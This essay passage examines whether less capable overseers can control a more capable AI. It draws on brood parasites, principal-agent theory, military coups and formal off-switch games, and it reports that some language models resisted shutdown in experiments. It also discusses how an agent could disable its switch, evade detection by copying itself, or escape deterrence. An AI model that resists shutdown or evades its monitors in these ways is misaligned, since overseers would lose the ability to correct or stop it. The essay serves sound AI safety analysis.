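Hinton's claim that there is only one such model is too strong. A common cuckoo hatches in another bird's nest, pushes out the other eggs or chicks, and gets the owners to raise it. In *Nestling cuckoos, Cuculus canorus, exploit hosts with begging calls that mimic a brood*, Davies, Kilner and Noble (1998) found that reed warblers fed a single cuckoo chick at about the same rate as four of their own. The cuckoo's size did not explain this, because the warblers brought less food to a blackbird or thrush chick of similar size. A begging cuckoo sounds like a whole nest of hungry warblers, and when the researchers played recordings of the call beside the blackbird chick, the warblers brought it as much food as they would bring a cuckoo.

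A cuckoo hatchling directs two experienced adult warblers, much as Hinton sees a human baby directing its mother. This similarity doesn't depend on whether adult cuckoos are less intelligent than warblers, and they may not be.

Some parasites control their hosts without having a brain. *The Life of a Dead Ant* (Andersen and colleagues, 2009) describes a fungus that infects carpenter ants in a Thai forest. The ants normally nest high in the canopy. Infected ants come down, bite into the underside of a leaf about 25 centimetres above the soil, and die there. The fungus then grows out of the body and releases its spores. When the researchers moved dead ants elsewhere, the fungus generally did worse, which suggests that the ants' descent to the leaf benefits the fungus.

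Less intelligent organisms can steer more intelligent ones quite reliably, but this can harm the one being steered. The warblers lose their brood and the ant loses its life, whereas a human mother at least passes on her genes. An overseer who wants a misaligned AI to work against its own aims is more like the cuckoo than the baby.

That position is precarious if the host can fight back. Many birds have evolved to recognise and throw out foreign eggs, and cuckoos have evolved eggs that look more like the host's. These changes are unplanned and take generations, whereas a capable AI that worked out how people were manipulating it might change its behaviour the same day. The warblers go on feeding the cuckoo because they do not know what it is. The mother is a better model for AI in this respect, because she knows how the baby is influencing her and still gets up to care for it.

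Natural selection produced the methods that the baby and the parasites use from a vast number of variants, most of which failed. People trying to control a very capable AI may not be able to tolerate many failures.

### Contraception

Natural selection has no intelligence, yet it shaped what humans want. It is the clearest case of a designer less intelligent than its product, if a process without purposes counts as a designer. It favoured genes that led to more copies of themselves. This gave humans a strong sex drive, which for most of history led to children. People have since learned to have sex without conceiving, and according to the United Nations, about 922 million women of reproductive age, or their partners, were using contraception in 2019.

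Hardly any of them wanted to remove the sex drive, so they only blocked its usual result. This is a problem for Hinton's argument about self-modification, which covers only removing an instinct. An AI might keep its instinct to make people contented but satisfy it by drugging them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, build a more general argument on such cases in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Natural selection rewarded the spread of genes, but it produced drives that happened to spread genes in the environment of the time. Once people were clever enough to invent things such as contraceptives and calorie-free sweeteners, they began satisfying those drives in ways that did not spread their genes. Training an AI also rewards results, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to produce drives that nobody chose. These drives might look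 harmless while the system has few options, but a far more capable system could find ways of satisfying them that people would not survive.

The best reply is that developers have much better tools than natural selection, as Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue in *AI is easy to control* (2023). Selection can change only the genes, which influence a brain's learning indirectly, and it gets feedback through survival and reproduction. Developers can directly adjust every connection in a network in response to each thing it does, and can test it in as many invented situations as they like. Belrose and Pope add that even evolution's crude method, which works through the brain's built-in rewards, reliably gives people empathy and parental love.

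Their last point is also the best support for Hinton's proposal. Contraception lets people have sex without reproducing, but people who use it still, for the most part, look after the children they have and want them to live.

The reply succeeds only as far as developers can see a drive going wrong in time to correct it. They can adjust every connection, but that is of limited use if they don't know which aims the connections produce. Tests help only if they include an option that would satisfy the drive without producing the intended result, and a designer less intelligent than the system may not think of one. Belrose and Pope show that the evolutionary record is a poor basis for predicting failure, but not that developers can already install a chosen aim in a system much more capable than themselves.

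### LeCun's guardrails

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks designers can specify the drives directly. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports that he called Hinton's idea a simplified version of his own "objective-driven AI", in which a system can act only to achieve the goals people give it, within built-in guardrails. His examples include empathy, subservience to humans, and many simple rules, such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. He considers these equivalent to animal instincts.

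The two proposals differ more than LeCun suggests, since Hinton thinks that keeping a superintelligent machine subservient won't work.

LeCun had described the design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). The system uses a model of the world to predict the results of possible actions, and a fixed part of the system assigns a penalty to each result. The system then looks for the actions with the lowest total penalty. Suppose a kitchen robot can carry a knife past a person, with a task penalty of 2, or take a longer way round, with a penalty of 5. A guardrail that adds 100 for bringing a blade near someone makes the robot take the longer way. Because the guardrail is part of every decision, the robot never has to learn the rule from examples.

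But the robot avoids only the dangers it predicts. If it fails to recognise a person under a blanket, it still gives the short route a cost of 2 and takes it. Better perception would fix this, and a more capable system might well have it. But greater capability doesn't fix a badly written guardrail, because a better planner is also better at finding actions that score well without doing what the designers intended. "Near a person" is fairly easy to turn into a number. Nobody has shown how to do the same for empathy or subservience in a way that a planner more capable than its designers couldn't exploit.

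LeCun also mentions that parental instincts lead people and many other animals to nurture helpless creatures of other species, including some they might otherwise eat. This is mildly encouraging because it means care does not require shared genes. But people who love their cats routinely have them neutered, and an AI could be just as fond of people and still make decisions for them that they would hate.

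Developers already try to train dispositions into chatbots by having people provoke bad answers and then teaching the model not to give them. Hinton told the Senate of Canada that this training is "pretty easy to overcome". He was talking about users tricking a model, not a model abandoning its training by itself, so the weakness doesn't refute his proposal. But it shows that current methods are far less robust than a mother's attachment. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast' Unless Robots Are Taught* (2026), researchers have no established way to make a superintelligent system consistently put human safety first.

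### The five questions

1. **Who designed whom?** Mothers and babies did not design each other, and natural selection shaped both. AI developers are in selection's position, with the advantages of foresight and much faster feedback.
2. **Does the stronger party want to escape the limit?** A mother may want a night's sleep, but she rarely wants to stop caring. The warblers would leave more offspring if they escaped the cuckoo, but they don't recognise it as a cuckoo.
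3. **Can the weaker party check results more cheaply than it could produce them?** A baby can tell whether it is fed and warm. It can't tell whether a vaccination is good for it, and will probably object to one that is.
4. **Can the weaker party survive a failure and correct it?** An abandoned baby dies unless someone else takes it in. The species survives, which is why selection could go on improving maternal care after countless individual failures. If all of humanity depended on one kind of AI mother, a failure might leave nobody to improve the next one.
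5. **How large is the gap?** It is large at birth, but it closes as the child grows up, so the mother's care has to bridge only a couple of decades. The gap between people and AI would probably widen, and the AI's care would have to last for as long as there were people.

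## Employers, servants and experts

Employees often take orders from people who know less than they do. Yann LeCun expects people and AI to work together on similar terms. At an Nvidia conference in March 2025, he said of future AI systems, including superintelligent ones, that "we're going to be their boss". Shibu (2025), in *‘We’re Going to Be Their Boss’*, also quotes him as saying that he likes working with people smarter than himself.

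In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener had drawn the opposite conclusion from slavery. He argued that slavery is self-contradictory as well as cruel, because an owner wants a slave intelligent enough to be useful but also obedient, and "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Wiener supposed that clever Greek philosophers must often have dominated the less intelligent Romans who owned them. He expected that machines, as they improved, would come closer to dominating people.

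### Wiener's slave and Samuel's reply

Wiener named no such slave. Roman historians do say that the emperor Claudius was controlled by his former slaves, especially one called Narcissus. But Narcissus lost his power and his life soon after Claudius died. Epictetus was a Greek philosopher enslaved in Rome, but he is not known to have run his owner's affairs. A clever servant can sometimes steer a master, but Roman masters had laws, soldiers and one another to support them, and Roman slavery lasted for centuries.

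Wiener's better argument was that a machine can act faster than people can understand it. He discussed an IBM checkers program that could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of learning. He wrote that people might eventually understand how such a machine reaches its decisions, but perhaps only long after it has finished the task. He compared its operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he can't sense his body's position. An overseer could likewise have a working off switch and not know when to use it. Wiener's example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier.

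Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* four months later. In the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he says that a machine "does not possess a will" and that, malfunctions aside, only what someone put into it comes out. He argues that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Wiener had already rejected the claim that nothing new can come out of a machine, citing the original play of learning programs.

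Samuel was right that a checkers program, unlike a slave, has no grievance. But the bottle factory can ruin its owner without a will of its own, because it does so by carrying out his instructions. It also doesn't help much that a machine's other intentions derive from the programmer's. Russell's argument about shutdown concerns this kind of intention, since staying switched on helps with almost any task. Samuel's account also fits current AI systems poorly, because developers train them on examples and cannot read most of the rules that result.

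Commenting on an earlier, less worried paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified". He explained that Wiener had not been worried in 1952 because he thought computers would always be far less complex than brains. Samuel conceded that this gap had narrowed but, without giving a new reason in these comments, said Wiener's reassuring conclusion was still valid.

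### Smart staff

LeCun wrote on social media that the staff of politicians and business leaders are often smarter than the leader, but most have no desire to take the leader's place. He thinks the drive to dominate comes from humans' evolution as a social species and has nothing to do with intelligence. Orangutans, he says, are clever but not social, and they lack this drive. He concludes that people will design AI to be like the very smart staff member who does not want to dominate.

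LeCun's observation about staff is correct, and it refutes Wiener's remark if that remark is meant as a general rule about people. But employers hire their staff rather than design them, and they hire from a population that mostly keeps its promises, fears the police and needs a salary. So the analogy shows that intelligence and obedience can go together, but LeCun's claim that developers will be able to combine them in a machine needs separate support.

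Most employees are also more capable than their boss in only one field. A finance director who can't judge an engineer's design can pay a second engineer to check it. If an AI system were more capable than people in every field, the only competent second opinion might come from another AI system, which would need checking too.

### The principal-agent problem

Economists study such relationships as principal-agent problems. A principal, such as a homeowner, delegates a task to an agent, such as a builder. The builder would like to finish quickly and cheaply, and knows things the homeowner can't see, such as how deep the foundations go. The problem arises only when the two have different interests and different information. The homeowner could trust a builder who shared her interests, even without seeing the work, and could refuse to pay for bad work if she saw everything. When an agent exploits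 its position to get more than the job would otherwise have to pay, economists call the extra an agency rent.

A contract is the obvious remedy, but no contract covers everything. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a deal over a crop of peas that fails to specify what happens if the peas are rotten. The paper suggests that contracts between people may be unavoidably incomplete, and that research on such contracts can help with AI. Courts and custom fill many of the gaps in contracts between people. A builder knows that he may not burn down the old house to save on demolition, even if the contract doesn't say so. Developers would have to get an AI system to respect such unwritten terms as well as understand them.

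*Scheming* is the usual word for an AI system secretly pursuing aims of its own. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that economists already have concepts for scheming, because it combines hidden information with misaligned goals. That description seems right, but whether the economists' remedies also apply to AI depends largely on whether scheming can be detected and punished.

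### How large a penalty deterrence needs

Suppose an agent gains *G* if it cheats and the principal doesn't notice. The principal notices with probability *d*, in which case the agent gets nothing from cheating and pays a penalty *F*. On average, cheating is then worth

(1 − *d*)*G* − *dF*

to the agent. It doesn't pay if this is zero or less, which means that *F* must be at least *G*(1 − *d*)/*d*. If the agent can keep the gain even after detection, *F* must be at least *G*/*d*. For a gain of 100, the two conditions give the following penalties.

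| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if the agent loses the gain | Penalty needed if it keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.2 | 400 | 500 |
| 0.01 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

A wider capability gap can lower *d* even if the overseer works just as hard. Suppose an overseer checks half of an agent's work at random and always recognises cheating when she sees it, so *d* is 0.5. If a more capable agent disguises its cheating so well that she recognises only one in 50 of the cases she checks, *d* falls to 0.01. She still checks half the work, but she needs a penalty 99 times as large to deter cheating.

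Roman slaveholders could rely on a rule that if a slave murdered his owner, all the slaves in the household would be executed. In AD 61, the authorities executed about 400 slaves after one of them murdered their owner, the city prefect Pedanius Secundus. The rule was monstrous. It also gave every slave a strong reason to report a plot, so it increased the chance of detection as well as the penalty. It would do nothing to deter an agent that didn't care what happened to the others.

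Penalties also have an upper limit. If the largest penalty a principal can impose is 400, deterring an agent from pursuing a gain of 100 requires a 20% chance of detection, and deterring it from pursuing a gain of 10,000 requires about 96%. An AI system that could permanently free itself from its overseers might gain a great deal by doing so, and the worst penalty they could impose is deletion.

Deletion may not even be a penalty. Taking away a system's computing power, retraining it or deleting it penalizes the system only if this sets back one of its goals. A system with no goals beyond its current task loses nothing if its developers delete it afterwards. A very capable system might also avoid the penalty after being detected, for example if it had already copied itself elsewhere. When *F* is zero, deterrence works only if detection is certain.

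Most employees don't make this calculation, because they would feel bad about stealing. The formula can include this reluctance as an amount subtracted from the agent's payoff whenever it cheats, whether or not anyone notices. With a gain of 100 and a 1% chance of detection, a reluctance worth 99 deters the agent without any penalty. LeCun's hopes for design rest on this arithmetic. It shows how much motivation could achieve where detection is poor, though the overseer still has to know that the reluctance is real.

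### Are smarter agents worse agents?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that more capable agents necessarily serve their employers less well. His *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* responds to Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who fears that people could gradually lose control to AI systems that pursue easily measured goals or seek influence. Hanson says the large literature on agency problems does not find that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Its models typically assume perfectly rational agents, yet the resulting rents and failures are modest. He expects losses to grow roughly in proportion to what agents produce, so people who delegate twice as much would lose about twice as much and still gain overall.

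Hanson asks readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing people to manage the kingdom. He thinks it is far from obvious that cleverer agents would leave the child worse off, and suspects the child would be better off with them.

England once had a king of that age, Edward V, who inherited the throne in April 1483 with his uncle Richard as protector. By the end of June Richard had taken the crown, and nobody is known to have seen the boy alive after that summer. Louis XIV, who became king of France at four, fared far better. Cardinal Mazarin ran his government until 1661 and left him a strong monarchy, while amassing one of the largest private fortunes in the country, an agency rent that Louis could afford. There is no sign that Richard was cleverer than Mazarin, but he had a plausible claim to the throne, which Mazarin lacked as an Italian-born cardinal.

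So Hanson is right that cleverness alone doesn't make an agent dangerous. But he also lists things that do make agency problems harder, including hidden actions, outcomes that are hard to interpret and agents who can easily coordinate. A more capable AI system could make each of these worse. Stuart Armstrong objected in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* that agents betray their principals as far as they can get away with it. On his view, the modest rents depend on institutions or rivals that keep the agents in check, and nobody can count on those to restrain powerful AI.

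In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) examined how far the economists' models apply to AI. After extensive searching and conversations with several contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most of the perfectly rational agents in Hanson's literature therefore work for equally rational principals. The great majority of the models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. Such a model can't show whether an AI would find an action nobody foresaw, because it assumes no such action exists.

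Economists could drop that assumption, but Carlier and Davidson doubt that doing so would reveal much. The modeller has to decide which harmful actions the agent can take and which of them the principal overlooks, and the result follows almost directly from those choices. Hanson replied in the comments that real principals are often unaware of what their agents can do, and that simple models such as supply and demand are useful too. He also said that Carlier and Davidson had misdescribed him, because he hadn't called the literature strong evidence against Christiano and had said only that the burden of argument lies with those who think AI is radically different.

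Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his scenario doesn't require unusually large rents. AI systems could accumulate influence from ordinary rents and use it against people later. Agency models don't cover this later use of influence. For example, such a model would include an employee's wages, but not her using them to buy a gun and shoot her employer.

Most of the models also assume that a court will enforce the contract. Carlier and Davidson find this plausible while AI systems are about as smart as people, or if powerful AI systems help with enforcement. They add that people would promptly stop using systems they couldn't hold to a contract, which seems optimistic because an owner may not notice a breach in time. Overall, they conclude that the existing literature provides little evidence for or against AI catastrophe, though new models might help to estimate how much AI agents would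 gain. The existing literature therefore offers little support for Hanson's view and none for his critics'.

### Civilian control of the military

Carlier and Davidson suggest that rulers killed by their own guards may be a closer parallel to many AI scenarios than the standard economic models. Armies pose the same problem on a larger scale, because civilian ministers give orders to people who hold most of the country's weapons and know much more about using them. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempted coups worldwide between 1950 and 2010, and about half succeeded. Yet some countries have gone centuries without one.

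The United States controls its military partly through law and money. Its constitution makes the president commander-in-chief and forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time. In April 1951 President Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, who had publicly challenged his policy of limiting the war in Korea. MacArthur was a national hero and knew far more about war than Truman did, but he gave up his command and went home. He had little choice, because the country's most senior officers supported the dismissal and the troops in Korea were ready to obey his successor.

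A general needs thousands of people to obey him, and each of them can refuse. In April 1961 four retired French generals, with the help of some army units, seized Algiers to stop Algeria from becoming independent. President de Gaulle broadcast an order forbidding soldiers to obey them. Conscripts heard it on their transistor radios, many refused to cooperate, and the revolt collapsed within days. To defeat the generals, de Gaulle only had to convince enough soldiers that the others would stay loyal.

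Past good behaviour is less reliable. Chile's army had a reputation for staying out of politics, and in August 1973 President Salvador Allende appointed Augusto Pinochet to lead it, believing him loyal. Nineteen days later Pinochet helped to overthrow him. By most accounts he joined the plot only in its last days, so even a perfect test of his intentions in August might have found nothing wrong.

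Civilians have also used hardware to control the military. From the 1960s the United States fitted many of its nuclear weapons with locks, so that troops could not use them without a code from above. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later wrote that the Air Force had set the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros to avoid delays, which the Air Force has denied. If Blair was right, the locks on those missiles were useless because the people they were meant to restrain had set the codes.

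Peter Feaver's book *Armed Servants* (2003) applies principal-agent theory to American civil-military relations. He argues that how faithfully officers follow civilian wishes depends partly on whether they expect civilians to notice and punish them if they don't. He also says that civilians have a right to be wrong, so officers should advise against a foolish policy and then carry it out if it is lawful. An overseer would need a more capable AI to accept the same principle, since the two will often disagree and the AI will often be correct.

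None of this requires ministers to be better strategists than their generals, but it does require an army of many people with separate consciences, who depend on the civilian state for pay and supplies. Copies of one AI model might lack that variety, so they could all share the same flaw. AI agents don't always act together, though. About 500 of the roughly 1,200 agents involved in the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face did not join the attack, but they did not stop the others.

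### When overseers can no longer judge

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) asks which institutional checks would survive a very large capability gap. He proposes six conditions for any arrangement that gives an artificial agent a role in government, and tries each on an existing institution. He then applies them to an imagined superintelligent system with limited legal authority over people, such as the power to verify compliance with treaties.

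| Condition | Existing institution | What Rost finds there | With a superintelligent authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: citizens can assess the reasons for decisions | COMPAS, a secret program for predicting reoffending that a US court let judges consult | Judges can still decide for themselves | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Accountability: it must answer for its actions | Independent central banks | Legislators can check inflation, question the bankers and replace them | Depends partly on technical progress |
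| Corrigibility: people can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators, with a six-month limit | Worked while they feared the consequences of staying | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination: people can effectively contest its power | The European Commission | Member states, parliament and courts can resist, though imperfectly | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity: it acts only where lower levels of government can't | National parliaments' power to object to draft EU laws | The Commission must reconsider but may go ahead | Fails, though better design might help |
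| Resilience: the wider system survives if it breaks down | Financial regulation after 2008 | More layers, but weak enforcement | Fails, though better design might help |

The Roman dictatorship shows how an arrangement can work for one ruler and not for another. Cincinnatus is said to have resigned in 458 BC after sixteen days, once he had dealt with the emergency. Rost attributes such restraint to the dictator's limited advantage over other Romans, his place in a community that expected him to step down, and the consequences he would face if he did not. Julius Caesar, who had an army loyal to him personally, became dictator for life in 44 BC, and senators ended his rule by murdering him.

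Rost's more original claim is that checks that now fail separately would start to fail together. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but legislators can still question its governor and appoint another. If nobody can evaluate an AI system's decisions, however, it doesn't help to publish its reasons or question it, and nobody knows when to impose a sanction. He thinks legitimacy, accountability and non-domination would all weaken, because each depends on people's ability to judge what the system is doing. A fourth check that depended on the same ability would add little protection.

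Rost's analysis is conceptual and doesn't measure how large a gap would cause the failure. Rost calls a gap radical when overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough for the usual checks to work, so the claim that those checks fail is partly true by definition. The claim that several of them rely on the same ability isn't true by definition, and people could test it on real institutions by seeing whether the checks weaken together where legislators understand an agency least.

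His case is also unusual because he puts the AI in authority over people. A system that writes software for a company needs no democratic mandate, so the conditions of legitimacy and non-domination apply to it less directly. But its owner still has to hold it to account and be able to correct it. Rost also describes how a system with limited authority could gain more without anyone breaking a rule. Legislators see that it does well in its first area and give it another, and each step is reasonable and properly authorised. He assumes throughout that the system at least tries to do its job, so the failures he describes don't depend on scheming.

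### The five questions

1. **Who designed whom?** Employers choose their staff, and armies spend years shaping recruits' loyalties, but both start with people who already have a conscience and a reason to fear prison. AI developers have far more influence over what they make, and can take much less for granted about it.
2. **Does the stronger party want to escape the limit?** Slaves had every reason to. Most employees would rather have the salary than the boss's job, and most officers in stable democracies think that taking power would be wrong.
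3. **Can the weaker party check results more cheaply than it could produce them?** A homeowner can see that the roof leaks without knowing how to build one. A government may have to fight a war to find out whether its generals' plan was any good.
4. **Can the weaker party survive a failure and correct it?** A firm can usually survive an embezzler. Chile got its democracy back in 1990, after more than sixteen years, but Edward V never got his throne back.
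5. **How large is the gap?** An army's advantage in force is enormous, but its officers think much as ministers do. Even the cleverest servant or general falls within the human range, so these cases say little about a system far outside it.

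## The off switch

President Truman could dismiss General MacArthur because thousands of other people would obey the order. An off switch would let an overseer stop a machine without relying on anyone's obedience, as long as the machine leaves the switch alone. It is the simplest safety mechanism, because the overseer only needs to know that the machine should stop, not understand what it is doing. Cutting the power, as Turing imagined, works on a toaster. The dispute is about machines that, unlike a toaster, can foresee being unplugged and do something about it.

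### Fetching the coffee

Stuart Russell argues that an AI more capable than people would protect itself even if it didn't fear death, because it can't achieve its goal once it is switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites his summary of the argument, that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Suppose a robot scores 1 if it delivers the coffee and 0 otherwise, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Its expected score is 0.9 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch first. If it pursues only the score, it will disable the switch.

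The psychologist Steven Pinker has replied much as Yann LeCun did. Russell quotes him as saying that such fears project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. But the coffee robot doesn't need that psychology to resist being switched off. It only has to calculate that it can't complete its task if it is off.

A better reply is that a machine may have several goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that staying switched on can help with one goal and conflict with another, such as respecting what people want. If the coffee robot also loses 0.5 whenever it defies a person, disabling the switch is worth only 0.5, so it leaves the switch alone. Thorstad adds that the argument has to cover machines whose actions would lead to catastrophe, and that a catastrophe would defeat many of the goals a machine might have.

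So resistance isn't inevitable, but developers do have to instil the reluctance to defy people, and give it enough weight.

In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar gave a formal reason to expect that ordinary training would not do this. As Thorstad describes their model, training determines a system's aims only in situations it has met, and all aims that fit its training are equally likely. In a new situation with one way to shut down and many ways to carry on, most of those aims favour carrying on, provided that the system cares enough about the future. Thorstad objects that trained systems apply what they learned to new cases, so one that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake. He seems right about current language models, so the theorem gives little reason to expect them to resist shutdown. It may apply better to situations unlike anything in a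 system's training.

### The off-switch game

Russell's remedy is to change the objective. *The Off-Switch Game*, which he wrote with three others, describes a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot is considering a single action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or defer, which means showing the human what it intends to do and waiting while she either allows it or switches the robot off.

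Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. She knows which, and the robot does not. Its options then have these expected values:

- acting: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot defers to the human because she will stop it only when that is better for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a human who always judges correctly is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The robot learns from her decision whether the action is good. Lightning could also switch the robot off, but it is no more likely to strike when the action is bad, so the robot has no reason to stay exposed to it.

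People make mistakes, though. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. A good action then goes ahead with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so deferring is worth

6(1 − *e*) − 8*e* = 6 − 14*e*.

When *e* is below about 0.43, this is better than switching off. Above that, the robot switches itself off, which makes it useless but harms nobody.

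If the robot is more confident, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, acting is worth 8.5 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10.5*e*. Deferring is then better only while *e* is below about 0.095, so the robot will bypass a human who is wrong one time in ten.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Deferring pays while the human's error rate is below | Above that rate, the robot |
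|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 43% | switches itself off |
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 33% | acts |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% | acts |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% | acts |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% | acts |

Once the robot expects acting to be worthwhile, the more confident it is, the less reason it has to defer to the human. If it is certain, and there is any chance that the human will make a mistake, it has no reason to defer. Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off.

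The danger is that an overconfident robot will act when it should defer to the human. Suppose the robot estimates a 95% chance that an action is good, but the true chance is 60%, and the human errs 10% of the time. The robot calculates an expected value of 8.5 for acting and 8.45 for deferring, so it acts. The true expected values are −2 for acting and 4.6 for deferring.

A wider capability gap makes people more like the toddler. The robot may grow surer of what they want as it learns more about them, while they become worse at judging its plans. Designers can't fix this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because it would then do little of value. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when it was as uncertain as the evidence warranted. When it had more actions to choose from, it lost more usefulness for the same incentive to defer. The researchers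 also acknowledge that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in their game. With other sources, the robot might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know and then decide for itself.

### An error in the program

The robot in the game may be unsure what the human wants, but its beliefs about what she might want are correct. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined what happens when a programming mistake makes those beliefs wrong. In one of his examples, an AI system can take a safe option worth 1 to the human or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. There is also a 10% chance that the programmers put a plus sign in place of a minus, which would make the system value the −50 outcome at +54.

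A faulty system always takes the risky option and carries on even when the human orders it to shut down. In 5% of cases, the system is faulty and the risky option is bad, and these cases lower her average payoff by 2.5. That is more than the 2 she could gain at best, so she would be better off without the system.

Carey then considered a system that shuts down on command, even if it calculates that it shouldn't. The human can order the safe option and shut the system down if it disobeys, so her expected result is 0.9. But if a faulty system can take a path on which the shutdown command never reaches it, it will, and her expected result is negative again.

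One countermeasure is to compensate the system for shutting down by giving it the same score it expected from continuing. It then has no reason to disable the button if doing so would lower its score even slightly. It will still disable the button for a small gain, such as being able to use the button's parts for something else.

Carey concluded that shutdown should depend on as few assumptions as possible, such as the correctness of one small, verified component. This seems right, because people most need an off switch when something else has already gone wrong. The proof in the off-switch game applies only to systems whose model of what people want is sound. Carey's component would work without a sound model, but it would have to prevent the system from bypassing it in any way.

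### What the overseer can't see

The human in the original game also knows everything that matters about the proposed action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes this assumption. In the paper's example, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs the old or new version of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

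| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version installed | +3 | −5 |
| New version installed | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should refuse when she has the old version, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree when she has the new one, where it is worth +2. The average payoff over all four cases is then 1. If the assistant instead runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4, or 1.75. So an assistant should sometimes act without asking the user, even if it shares her aims exactly and she is perfectly rational.

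This problem would disappear if the assistant could tell the user which code it had. She could then make the right choice every time, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that a system which can pass on everything it has observed can always defer. But they also found cases in which giving the human more information, or allowing only a little communication, made the system defer less often.

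An overseer of a much more capable system would probably have only partial remedies, because the system could know far more than it could ever explain to her. In the same model, a system that knows everything the human knows never needs to defer to her.

### Agents that accept shutdown

In 2015 Nate Soares and three colleagues introduced the word *corrigible* for a system that cooperates when its creators try to correct it. According to Thorstad's list of their requirements, such a system tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes. The formal definition in *Human Control* (2023) counts a system as shut down only if any subagents, or helpers, have shut down too.

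Developers could try making shutdown attractive to an agent. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) notes that an agent that seeks its own shutdown is fairly safe but not very useful, because it stops instead of doing its work. Soares and his colleagues looked for something in between, but the best they could manage, according to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, was an agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

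The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a theorem in 2024 that explains why the middle ground is so narrow. He wanted an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and is otherwise competent. In Thorstad's account of the theorem, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed will try to prevent the press, and one that prefers what would follow a press will press the button itself. Most of Thornley's six assumptions are familiar conditions of consistent choice. The most important one here is that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only what happens afterwards.

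Thorstad objects that a request to stop changes the situation, because it is evidence that something is wrong and because an agent that cares about human wishes will be reluctant to defy them. His dog would rather eat what is in its mouth, but drops it when he asks. This is a fair objection to using the theorem to predict how all capable agents will behave. But the example depends on the dog already caring what its owner wants. Asking Carey's faulty system to stop achieves nothing, because it is pursuing a different goal.

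Thornley's proposed solution is to design agents that choose competently between two courses of events of the same length but have no preference between a longer one and a shorter one, so they have no reason to give anything up for more time. Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others trained simple agents of this kind in small grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can press a button to make the game last longer. Thorstad reports that the agents scored close to the maximum for both usefulness and neutrality about length.

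Thorstad thinks a neutral agent gives up too much. Suppose an agent could collect one coin in a short game and ten in a long one. An ordinary agent would extend the game and get ten, whereas a neutral agent picks the length at random and averages 5.5. The usefulness score doesn't capture this loss, because it compares each agent only with the best possible result for a game of the same length. Thorstad is right about the loss, but an agent that will do whatever it takes to get the longer game is also hard to switch off. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely an agent that isn't neutral is to resist shutdown.

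### Do language models resist?

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported in 2025 that some language models resisted being shut down. In the fuller version of the experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues, which Thorstad describes, thirteen models were given a list of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a message saying that its next request for a problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

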